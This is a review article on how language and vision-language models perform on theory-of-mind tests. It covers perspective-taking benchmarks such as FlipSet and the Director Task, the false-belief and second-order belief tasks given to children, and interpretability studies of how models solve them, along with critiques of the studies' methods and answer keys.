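*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 103 models on FlipSet, the largest of these tests. Each picture shows an upright card printed with a string such as "81" and a plush monkey behind it, facing the back of the card. The model has to choose what the monkey sees from four options: the correct answer, the string as the camera sees it, a similar-looking string and an unrelated one. The test uses 28 strings, each presented with the options in 12 different orders.

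The models averaged 9.0 per cent, far below the chance level of 25 per cent, and the best scored 33.9 per cent. About 76 per cent of all answers repeated the camera's view. (The paper's abstract reports this as a share of the errors, but the categories of answers add up to 100 per cent only if it is a share of all answers, which makes it about 83 per cent of the errors.) The models were consistently picking the camera's view rather than guessing, because guessing would have produced an average near 25 per cent.

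To find out why, Wang and colleagues gave 24 of the models three tasks with the same pictures. The models averaged 90.4 per cent on recognising that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, 26.1 per cent on rotating the string with no monkey's view to consider, and 10.3 per cent on the full question, which requires both. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models have both skills but fail to combine them. They multiplied each model's first two scores to get the score it should reach on the full question, and 22 of the 24 models fell below it. Multiplying the average scores gives about 24 per cent (0.904 × 0.261).

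The trouble with this argument is that 26.1 per cent is barely above chance. Most of these models could hardly rotate the strings, so there was little skill to combine. Multiplying the raw scores also counts lucky guesses as skill. If a model can work out a proportion k of the rotations and guesses the rest from four options, its expected score s is:

s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (s − 0.25)/0.75

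On the full question, one of the options is the string as it appears in the picture. If a model picks that option whenever it can't work out the rotation, its score should be k, with no points gained from guessing.

| Model | Rotation score | Expected score on full question (k) | Actual score on full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.5% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 51.4% | 35.2% | 31.0% |
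| Average of 24 models | 26.1% | 1.5% | 10.3% |

Wang and colleagues use the two named models to illustrate the failure to combine skills, and both models had perfect scores on recognising that the views differ. Poor rotation and a tempting wrong option are enough to explain nearly all of their shortfall. Consistent with this, scores on the full question correlated at 0.75 with rotation and at 0.01 with recognising different views.

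The 90.4 per cent may also overstate what the models understood. Every string was chosen to look different from the monkey's side, so the right answer to that question was probably always the same. A model biased towards that answer could have scored high.

A more basic problem is that the answer key rotates the strings, turning "d" into "p", as if someone had turned a page upside down on a table. But the card in the pictures is upright and the monkey is behind it. If the card were see-through, the monkey would see a mirror image, and "d" would become "b". If it were ordinary card, the monkey would see a blank back. The rotated and mirrored versions look almost the same for "81", but not for most of the strings.

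At least one model, DeepSeek-VL-7B, lost a mark this way when it answered that a card with the letter "q" would look like a "p" from the opposite side. That is correct for a see-through card, but the answer in the key is "b". For some strings, such as "nod", the mirror image wasn't among the options. Many answers repeated the camera's view, which is wrong on either reading, so the key isn't the reason for those errors. But because of the key, a high score on FlipSet would show skill at turning strings upside down, and not necessarily at working out what the monkey sees.

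### The Director Task on models of 2026

Two studies from 2026 gave the Director Task to newer models. Both tested level 1, so they don't update the level-2 results above, which come from models from 2025 or earlier.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on twelve scenes with three blocks and a partition that hid one block from the director. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly listed the blocks the director could see 71.3 per cent of the time. When the director asked for the largest or smallest block, the models chose the right one 12.0 per cent of the time. Nearly all the correct choices came from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which got all twelve scenes right. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, got none right. In a control without the partition, all seven models that took it chose correctly in every scene, so they could follow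 the instruction and compare sizes.

*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results from 160 similar scenes, each presented five times. The hidden block was always the largest. The models reasoned before answering, and the prompt explained that the director could see a block only if nothing stood in the way. GPT-5.5 now chose the right block 92.9 per cent of the time. The two studies also differed in wording and in how they labelled the blocks, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

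Guo and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. In one version they first asked which blocks the director could see. In another they kept this question and added that the director didn't know about the hidden block and that the director referred only to visible ones. A dash means they didn't run that version.

| Model | Right block, no question first | Hidden block, no question first | Hidden block, question first | Hidden block, question and added explanation |
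|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 0.3% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 91.1% | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36.0% | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6% | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.8% | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.3% | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
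| Muse Glimmer-30B | 56.0% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |

Asking what the director could see made most of the models much more likely to choose the block the director couldn't see. They could still work out the director's view. In one set of runs with this question, the six GPT models other than Astra listed exactly the blocks the director could see 88 to 97 per cent of the time. When Guo and colleagues asked which block the director meant, instead of which block the model would move, asking about the director's view had little or no such effect.

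They argue that the first question changes how the models interpret the second. Having already considered the director's view, a model takes "which number will you move?" as a question about its own view. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning supports this. In 318 of the 334 cases where it chose the hidden block after the first question, its reasoning treated the block as one the director couldn't see. The added explanation, which serves the same purpose as Keysar's instructions to human participants, removed most of these choices. Choosing the hidden block is therefore poor evidence that these models can't take the director's perspective.

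Muse Glimmer-30B, by contrast, listed the visible blocks correctly only 65 per cent of the time, and its list was wrong in 161 of the 163 cases where it chose the hidden block after the question. The added explanation hardly helped, because the model had already misidentified what the director could see.

Some of the remaining errors are unrelated to perspective. The blocks were numbered, and when GPT-5.6 Luna was not asked the first question, 32 per cent of its answers chose the visible block with the highest number, which was not the largest in size. The model seems to have taken "the largest block" to mean the one with the largest number, a misreading that different labels would have prevented.

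## False belief: predicting what someone will do when they are mistaken

People act on what they saw earlier as well as on what they see now. If something has changed since then, they act on a mistaken belief, and someone who knows what they saw can predict what they will do. Psychologists test this ability with two kinds of story, one about an object that somebody moves and one about a container with a misleading label.

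### The two tasks, and when children pass them

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a different cupboard. The children then pointed to where they thought Maxi would look. No child aged three to four was right in both versions of the story, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

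The Sally–Anne version adds two control questions: where the object really is, and where it was at the beginning. Baron-Cohen and colleagues gave this version to twenty autistic children in 1985. All twenty answered the control questions correctly, but sixteen were wrong about where Sally would look. About 85 per cent of the typically developing children and a similar share of the children with Down's syndrome passed.

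Perner and two colleagues introduced the mislabelled-container task in 1987. A child opens a tube of Smarties, finds a pencil inside, and has to say what a friend who hasn't looked will think is in the tube. Unlike Maxi's belief, which was true until his mother moved the chocolate, the friend's belief was never true. It comes from the packaging, so the task also requires some knowledge of what labels are for.

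In 2001 Henry Wellman and colleagues combined the results of 178 false-belief studies. Children were right about half the time at three years and eight months, and about three-quarters of the time a year later. At two and a half, they were wrong more than 80 per cent of the time, more often than if they had been guessing, because they kept answering with what was actually true.

Much younger children seem to do better when nobody asks them a question. Airenti (2015), in *Theory of mind*, describes experiments that measure where and how long infants look while watching someone with a false belief. By this measure, 15-month-olds expect the person to act on the mistake. One explanation is that people have two systems, a fast but rigid one that infants already use and a slower, flexible one that develops with language. Another is that three-year-olds misunderstand the spoken question and point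 to where Sally should look. Airenti argues that infants are good at dealing with people but don't yet represent beliefs, since 15-month-olds can't plan a deception or recognise one.

The looking results are also less secure than they once seemed. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four well-known tests that track people's gaze, and only one reliably gave the original result. Even that result disappeared after they removed flaws in the test's design. Language models take a written version of the spoken task, so they are best compared with children of about four and older.

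### A rule that gives the right answer

One rule is enough for nearly all of these stories: a character's belief is the last value among the events that the character witnessed. Suppose a story has n events, event t puts the object in place v(t), and W(t) is the set of characters who witness event t. Then:

where the object is = v(n)

where character c thinks it is = v(k), where k is the largest t for which c is in W(t)

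The character is mistaken when v(k) and v(n) differ. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, uses a story about two men and a cat that works like this:

| Event | Where the cat is | Who witnesses it |
|---|---|---|
| John puts the cat in the basket | Basket | John and Mark |
| Mark moves the cat while John is at school | Box | Mark |

The last event John witnessed put the cat in the basket, so he will look there. Mark will look in the box.

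"Witnessing" has to include every way of finding out. If Mark phones John to tell him about the move and John believes him, the call counts as an event John witnessed, with the value "box". If the containers are made of glass, John finds out as soon as he walks in. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which events each person witnessed, because after that the answer is a simple lookup.

The rule has exceptions, since people forget things, disbelieve what they hear, or guess that a cat has climbed out of its basket. It also doesn't refer to minds, and a short computer program can apply it. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the respondent tracked who had access to which information, but much weaker evidence that it has a concept of belief.

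### The first claims and the first alterations

The argument over language models began in February 2023, when Kosinski posted the first version of his paper. He tested models on new false-belief stories of both kinds. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (a GPT-3.5 model from November 2022), solved 90 per cent of them. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text. This version had no true-belief controls.

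Within weeks, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered two of these stories in four ways each. One was the cat story, and the other was about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Each alteration made the original answer wrong, but GPT-3.5 kept giving it.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
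| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend, whom Sam believes, has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
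| The cat is on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is on the first one | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | John thinks the cat is in the first place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the first place | 99% |

Some of these answers depended on small details of the prompt. When the model had to complete a sentence about where Mark would look, instead of what he thought, the probability of the wrong answer fell from 99 to 54 per cent. In the transparent-bag story, Ullman also asked the model to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, and its top answer changed from popcorn to chocolate when the prompt contained an accidental double space.

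One item is flawed. If Sam can't read the label or see into the bag, she has no reason to believe the bag holds either chocolate or popcorn, so neither answer is right. The other seven are sound, and a respondent applying the tracking rule would pass them all.

Ullman argued that a few failures like these should count for more than many successes. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a times table, and scoring it at 99 per cent for multiplication would be misleading. Kosinski replied that eight examples built from two stories are weak evidence of how often a model fails. A model might also fail the glass-container stories because it doesn't understand transparency.

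Both points are reasonable. The average matters for estimating how often a model will be right about ordinary stories, but the exceptions matter more for a claim that it has learned something like the tracking rule. It's hard to explain all of the exceptions by a poor grasp of physics, because a model doesn't need to know about glass to work out where Mark thinks he put the cat.

### What true-belief controls exclude

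Later in 2023, Kosinski revised his test at reviewers' request. The new version had 40 tasks, half of each kind. Each task had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and copies of all four with the two places or contents swapped. The table shows how three shortcuts do on the cat story and its controls.

| Scenario | Where John will look | Always name the first place | Always name where the cat is | Assume John is mistaken |
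|---|---|---|---|---|
| John is away when Mark moves the cat | Basket | Right | Wrong | Right |
| John watches Mark move the cat | Box | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Mark moves the cat, then phones to tell John | Box | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Mark takes the cat out and puts it back | Basket | Right | Right | Wrong |

Each shortcut gives at least one wrong answer. For example, a respondent who simply prefers the word "basket" fails on the swapped copies. Every scenario also included a control question about where the cat really was. This made 16 answers per task, and a model had to get all 16 right to pass. Random guessing between the two places would pass once in 65,536 attempts on average.

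Under these rules, text-davinci-003 passed only 20 per cent of the tasks. Changing the stories had lowered its score from 90 to 60 per cent, and adding the true-belief controls lowered it to 20. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, with 90 per cent on the container tasks and 60 per cent on the moved-object tasks.

Kosinski says this score matches that of six-year-olds, but in Wellman's figures children reach about 75 per cent before they turn five. The comparison is loose because the children were scored far more leniently.

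He also found that the models' scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98, and took this as a sign that both depend on a single ability. That conclusion seems too strong. His eleven models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and across such a wide range almost any two language tests would correlate, just as unrelated skills do among children aged 7 to 13.

Even with these controls, a program could pass all eight versions of the cat story by checking for two cues. If the text contains the phrase "While John is away" and nobody makes a phone call, it names the first place. Otherwise, it names the last. These cues wouldn't work for every task, because the plots vary, but a model trained on enough stories could learn many such links. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) made a related criticism in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, asking for tests of other explanations, such as associative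 learning. The two-cue program would fail if the containers were glass, which is a good reason to use alterations like Ullman's alongside true-belief controls.

### Were the alterations really trivial?

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested Ullman's idea on a larger scale. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.) They gave 15 models 183 questions, which combined 40 of Kosinski's original stories with true-belief versions and up to four alterations of each.

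GPT-4 answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly, well above the 32 per cent it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. But it got every question right for only 57 per cent of the stories. The older text-davinci-003 did slightly better, with 79 and 61 per cent. On a separate set of moved-object stories, with some information left out or repeated, GPT-4 scored 52 per cent, compared with 87 per cent on Kosinski's stories. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models had some ability but that it wasn't robust. All of these models date from early 2023 or earlier.

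Strachan and colleagues tested the assumption, shared by everyone in this argument, that people would pass the altered stories easily. People and models both scored at ceiling on the standard stories. On the altered ones, the GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but the 757 human participants also failed on half of the alterations. Strachan and colleagues point out that many of these alterations also change the physical situation. A person who gets the glass-container story wrong may be following the familiar script, or may not have thought about the glass.

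This result doesn't fully excuse the models' failures, because people did pass the other half. But it does mean that a wrong answer to an altered story isn't enough to show that a respondent lacks theory of mind, and that researchers need a human score for each alteration. Adults also make errors on ordinary false-belief stories. As *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, Birch and Bloom found in 2007 that adults who knew where an object was overestimated the probability that a mistaken character would look there.

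### Stories chosen because a model fails them

Ullman wrote his alterations by hand, as did Shapira's team. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) automates the process with a program called ExploreToM, which builds stories from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. For each action, the researchers programmed what changes in the world and what each character now believes. The program therefore applies the tracking rule, with additions for cases such as a character who watches in secret or is distracted by a phone.

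The program then searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It extends a story three actions at a time, asks the model questions about the result, and continues from the versions on which the model does worst. The belief tracker produces the answer key without using a language model. In a check of 100 questions, human answers agreed with the key 99 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o's accuracy on these stories fell as low as 9 per cent, a figure that other papers often repeat. That was in the hardest of 18 settings, in which characters move objects both between containers and between rooms. In the easiest setting, GPT-4o scored 77 per cent. On a random sample of questions from all the stories the program had built to make it fail, it scored 61 per cent. Because the program kept stories on which the model had failed, even the 61 per cent doesn't estimate how well GPT-4o does on stories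 in general. The 9 per cent shows that the model's weaknesses are easy to find, but it can't be compared with the 75 per cent that GPT-4 scored on Kosinski's tasks.

Many of the errors had little to do with differences in what the characters believed. Sclar and colleagues separated questions whose answer depends on which character is asked about from questions with the same answer for every character. GPT-4o scored 58 per cent when the answer depended on the character and 37 per cent when it did not. A model that loses track of where things are will also be wrong about what people believe, so it can fail a false-belief test without having any particular trouble reasoning about beliefs.

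Sclar and colleagues also generated stories at random and found that in at least 78 per cent of them, no question required separating one character's view from another's. If ordinary text is similar, a model can usually answer questions about people just by knowing the facts. They trained a small Llama model on ExploreToM stories to see whether better material helps. Its score on ToMi, a widely used set of moved-object stories, rose from 68 to 95 per cent, but its score on FANToM, a test based on long conversations, stayed below 1 per cent. The large improvement on stories like those in its training didn't carry over to a very different format.

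### Results published in 2026

More recent work suggests that reasoning models handle changes in wording and plot more consistently than other models do. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models including GPT-5, Claude and Grok-4. Ullman's stories had been public for years, so they wrote new ones with the same kinds of alteration. They think the greater consistency reflects greater reliability in finding the right answer, not a new kind of reasoning about minds.

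Smaller models still struggle when they can't reason step by step. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models from families such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. They used 192 moved-object passages, half of them true-belief controls, and balanced which place the passage mentioned first and last. Each passage ended in an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and they compared the probabilities each model gave the two places.

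Only 14 of the 41 models (34 per cent) gave answers that depended reliably on whether John had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, where chance is 50, and the best models reached 74.5 per cent. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The 613 people who each completed one passage were right 82.7 per cent of the time, which sets a lower human baseline than the near-perfect results of Strachan's participants.

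Both people and models were also more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The word "thinks" seems to imply that John is wrong, so a test that always uses it will raise scores on false-belief stories and lower them on true-belief ones.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) follows one of the best of these models, OLMo 2 13B, through its training. The model's answers about the facts of a story improved before its answers about false beliefs, and generally remained more accurate. We would expect this order if tracking beliefs depends on tracking events.

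A correct final answer can hide mistakes along the way. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) had models list what every character in a story believes, instead of answering one question. The best model scored 61.6 per cent on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect beliefs. The models had most trouble working out which facts each character knew, which is also the hard part of the tracking rule. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists for the 895 stories, after the researchers had checked its work against human lists for 21 others. Some of the 38-point shortfall may therefore reflect disagreement about which beliefs are worth listing.

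None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from the Director Task, where GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna usually listed correctly what another person could see. Tong and colleagues found ceiling scores on older task types, so a plain Sally–Anne story probably no longer distinguishes leading models from one another.

### How two models find the answer

All the evidence so far comes from models' answers. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internals of two mid-sized models from 2024, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it. They wanted to know whether the models use something specific to beliefs, a memorised story pattern, or a more general procedure.

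The researchers studied attention heads, small components that each take information from earlier words in the text and pass it on to later stages of processing. Qwen has 1,920 of them in 48 layers. To find out what a head contributes, they recorded its output at the end of one prompt, inserted it at the same point in a matched prompt, and checked whether the model's answer changed.

The choice of prompts is what makes the method informative. Take these two stories about a food truck:

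- Story A: the truck is on Juniper Lane. Alice watches its owner drive it to Elm Avenue, then leaves.
- Story B: the truck is on Elm Avenue. Alice leaves, and then its owner drives it to Juniper Lane.

In both stories, Alice will go to Elm Avenue, but her belief is out of date only in story B. We can copy one head's output from story A into story B. If the head carries the answer, the model's answer should stay the same, because both stories have the same answer. If it carries the information that Alice is up to date, the model should switch to Juniper Lane, the truck's current location in story B. Juniper Lane is the wrong answer to both stories, so the model can't simply have copied it from story A.

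For every head, Sahin and colleagues measured how far the swap moved the model towards the predicted answer:

score = (predicted − original) after the swap − (predicted − original) before the swap

Here "predicted" and "original" are the model's raw scores for the two places, before it converts them into probabilities. In Qwen, the heads that responded to an out-of-date belief were mainly in layers 29 to 35. Other prompt pairs, which changed the answer but kept the state of the belief the same, picked out a mostly different group of heads in layers 36 to 46. When both changed at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (r = 0.98). The model seems to compute whether the belief is out of date and then retrieve the matching location.

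The researchers then repeated the test with scenarios that involve no beliefs. In one version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the truck is in the picture. Another version uses a few lines of Python. `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, so b keeps its old contents when a changes. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so b changes too. The copied list is like Alice's belief in story B, since neither is updated after the later change.

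Largely the same heads mattered in each case. Across all 1,920 heads in Qwen, scores correlated at 0.87 between beliefs and code, 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, and 0.85 between photographs and code. Most heads have almost no effect on any of these tasks, so the correlations depend on a few important ones. The overlap between beliefs and photographs was similar in Gemma, but the researchers ran the Python comparison only on Qwen.

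A correlation doesn't prove that the heads send the same signal in each task. To test this, Sahin and colleagues calculated how the outputs of 22 heads differ between up-to-date and out-of-date photographs, then added this difference to the same heads' outputs while Qwen was reading belief stories. The photograph difference pushed the model towards the opposite answer slightly more strongly than the difference taken from belief stories did. The difference taken from Python code had about three-quarters of the effect. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with the belief-story difference having only 36 per cent of the effect of the code difference on Python prompts.

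These results make it unlikely that Qwen is just reciting the Sally–Anne story, which has no counterpart in a Python list. They also suggest that the part of the process the researchers found is not specific to minds. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a related arrangement where the believed value and the real one share a single slot, and the model separates them by how it routes information. People may work differently, since the right temporoparietal junction, a region at the side of the brain, usually responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, though researchers dispute how specialised it is.

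Another experiment suggests that the signal is only part of the explanation. Sahin and colleagues took the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories at layer 41 of Qwen and subtracted it while the model read false-belief stories. The answer-fetching heads then attended more to the current location than to the old one. Yet accuracy fell only from 96.9 to 94.2 per cent, and subtracting a random signal of the same size had about the same effect (94.7 per cent). Adding the difference to true-belief stories cut accuracy from 92.9 to 64.4 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent for a random signal. So the signal can make Qwen treat a correct belief as a false one, but Qwen apparently has other ways of getting false-belief stories right. The study can't rule out that some of these are specific to beliefs.

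The stories were also very simple. They came from three templates, and each had only one old value and one current value, so knowing that a belief is out of date is enough to determine the answer. Suppose instead that someone moves the cat three times and John sees only the first two moves. The tracking rule gives the place where the second move put the cat, but a signal that John's belief is out of date doesn't distinguish that place from earlier ones. Two characters with different outdated beliefs would raise the same problem. Sahin and colleagues suggest testing such cases and checking whether the same heads matter in the more complicated stories that ExploreToM generates.

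## Second-order belief: what one person thinks another person thinks

People hold beliefs about each other's beliefs, and these can be wrong too. A mother who has hidden a birthday present may think her son suspects nothing when he has already found it. Her belief about what he thinks is a second-order belief. Such beliefs matter whenever people keep secrets or tell lies, and understanding irony may also depend on them.

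### The ice-cream van

In 1985 Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer published the first test of second-order belief, a story about an ice-cream van. John and Mary see the van in the park, and the ice-cream man tells them he will be there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then changes his mind and tells John that he is going to the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too, but John doesn't know that she has been told. The experimenter asks the child being tested where John thinks Mary will go to buy ice cream.

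| Event | Where John thinks the van is | Where Mary thinks the van is | Where John thinks Mary thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man tells both children he will stay in the park | Park | Park | Park |
| Mary goes home, and the man tells John he is moving to the church | Church | Park | Park |
| The man meets Mary and tells her too | Church | Church | Park |

The right answer is the park. By the end, both children know where the van is, and the only false belief left is John's belief that Mary still thinks it is in the park.

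A child who forgets that the man met Mary will also answer "the park", without thinking about John. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) describes catching this with an extra question about whether Mary knows that the van is at the church. Children generally pass the test at six or seven, two or three years after they pass the Sally–Anne task.

### Shorter stories and younger children

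That delay might mean that children first have to discover that people can have beliefs about beliefs, or only that the ice-cream story is long and hard to remember. Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015), in *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic*, call these the conceptual change and complexity-only positions, and note that the evidence for them rests largely on two stories.

The second is the birthday puppy story, which Kate Sullivan and two colleagues introduced in 1994. Peter's mother has hidden a puppy in the basement for his birthday, but tells him she got him a toy. Peter goes to the basement for his roller skates and finds the puppy, but his mother doesn't see him. Then his grandmother phones and asks his mother what Peter thinks he is getting. The child being tested has to say what the mother answers.

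*A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism* (Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan, 1994) reports that almost half of the preschoolers in the earlier study, aged between four and five and a quarter, could answer such a question and justify the answer. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan then gave the puppy story and a similar one to 12 autistic people and 12 people with an intellectual disability, all of whom had passed a first-order test. Seven of the autistic group and eight of the other group were right about the false belief in both stories. In 1989, Simon Baron-Cohen gave the ice-cream story to ten autistic participants who had passed a first-order test, and none got it right. The two studies tested different autistic people, so the shorter story may not account for the whole difference.

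The puppy story is also easier in ways that have little to do with length. Just before the final question, the experimenter reminds the child that the mother doesn't know Peter saw the present, so the child doesn't have to keep that fact in mind. The right answer, "a toy", is also what the mother said earlier, so a child could repeat it without working it out. The explanations don't rule this out. Of the 29 correct answers in the two groups, 16 came with an explanation about the deception, such as that the mother wanted to surprise Peter, which would be just as true if Peter had never gone down to the basement.

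Memory seems to matter. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, gave 89 Turkish children the puppy story and a story about hidden chocolate. Of the children aged about four and a half to six and a half, 34 per cent were right about both, compared with 58 per cent of the older group, who were up to almost nine. The children also did a listening task in which they judged whether sentences were true and then recalled the last word of each in reverse order. In the younger group, second-order scores correlated at 0.51 with scores on this task, but at only 0.15 with scores for repeating lists of words. However, the younger children averaged only 0.34 out of 6 on the listening task, so at least two-thirds of them must have scored zero, and the correlation depends on a few children.

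Memory load affects adults too. In a study by Margaret McKinnon and Morris Moscovitch, which the same paper describes, young adults did worse on second-order than on first-order questions when they had to do a demanding memory task at the same time. Without the extra task, their second-order reasoning was fine. Memory probably explains a good part of the children's delay. It's harder to conclude that it explains all of it, because the shorter stories not only reduced the memory load but also gave away part of the reasoning.

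### The tracking rule, one level up

The rule for first-order beliefs was that a character's belief is the last value among the events that the character witnessed. For second-order beliefs, only the events that one character knows the other witnessed count:

where A thinks B thinks it is = v(k), where k is the largest t for which A knows that B witnessed event t

As before, v(t) is the place where event t puts the object, and being told about an event counts as witnessing it. In the ice-cream story, as far as John knows, the last thing Mary heard about the van was that it would stay in the park.

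Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya (2016), in *Second-order false-belief tasks*, use formal logic to reach a similar rule. They start from a "principle of inertia", by which a belief stays the same until the person gets information to the contrary. In a second-order story, they argue, the respondent has to see that one character is applying this principle to the other. Their proof for the first-order task is contained in their proof for the second-order one. They take this as support for conceptual change, but the same structure also makes the task longer to work through, so the logic alone can't show which of the two positions is right.

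The rule also covers a version of the Sally–Anne task in which Sally watches through the keyhole, without Anne knowing, as Anne moves Sally's marble from the basket to the box. The question is where Anne thinks Sally will look. As far as Anne knows, Sally last saw the marble being put in the basket, so the answer is the basket.

Younger children usually say "the box", and it isn't clear why. They may be reporting where the marble is or answering the simpler question of where Sally will look, and "the box" is the correct answer to both. The ice-cream story has the same problem, because the van is at the church and Mary knows it.

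A third location separates the two errors. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, used a story in which Murat puts chocolate in a drawer and his sister Ayla later moves it:

| Event | Where the chocolate is | Does Murat witness it? | Does Ayla know that he does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat puts the chocolate in the drawer | Drawer | Yes | Yes |
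| Ayla moves it, and Murat secretly watches through the window | Toy box | Yes | No |
| Their mother moves it while both children are out | TV stand | No | No |

The child is asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The correct answer is "the drawer." Answering "the toy box," where Murat will really look, indicates that the child took the question as a first-order one about where Murat will look. Answering "the TV stand" indicates that the child is reporting where the object really is.

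They tested 72 Dutch children aged five and six with stories built on the same principle as this one. Of the wrong answers, 65 per cent were first-order readings, 29 per cent reported reality and 6 per cent were "I don't know". Only 17 per cent of all answers were right, well below the chance level of 33 per cent, but the researchers had left out seven children who got both of their questions right. Including them would raise the figure to about 25 per cent.

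The balance of errors varies between groups of children. The same paper discusses preliminary results from preschools in low-income areas, where 60 per cent of answers reported reality and about 20 per cent were first-order readings. The Dutch children had also answered a first-order question just before the second-order one, which may have put the first-order answer in their minds.

### How language models have done

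*Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (Van Dijk, 2025) includes a study, first published in 2023 with Max van Duijn and others, that compared 11 language models with 73 Dutch and international schoolchildren. Four of the models were base models, trained only to predict text, and seven were also trained to follow instructions. The second-order test was the ice-cream story with new names, and with a fountain and swings instead of the park and the church. A correct answer earned one point, and an explanation of it earned up to two more.

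Most of the larger models beat children aged seven and eight on the first-order story but not on the second-order one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the children on both, but they also fell well below the children's average on a completely new second-order scenario written for the study. That average was low, at 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because the children had to read from a screen and type their explanations. The children's average came from the standard story, so it isn't clear how they would have done on the new one.

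Children aged nine and ten took a different test, in which they judged whether statements about a long story were true. Some statements concern nested mental states, such as what Helen thought Sam believed about what she knew. Others only require remembering the same number of facts. The children's scores on mental states dropped after the first level of nesting and stayed low, while their scores on facts mostly stayed above 85 per cent. Among the models, only GPT-4 did consistently well.

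Two other studies went beyond the second order. Hi-ToM, a benchmark that Yufan Wu and colleagues published in 2023, has moved-object stories with questions up to the fourth order, and models including GPT-4 did worse as the order rose. In 2024 Winnie Street and colleagues gave models and adults 140 true-or-false statements about short stories, half of them about mental states from the second to the sixth order. GPT-4 matched the adults overall and beat them at the sixth order. Differences between the tests make these results less contradictory. Hi-ToM requires naming a location after a long series of moves, while the 2024 test requires judging whether a statement fits a short social story, where guessing would be right half the time on average.

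All of these models are now old. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested six newer ones, though even these date from 2025 or earlier. The model had to bring about a belief instead of reporting one. For example, it might have to make Liam think that Ava thinks the coffee machine is in the kitchen, when Ava knows it isn't. To do this, the model moves objects and sends characters in and out of rooms, which controls what each character sees.

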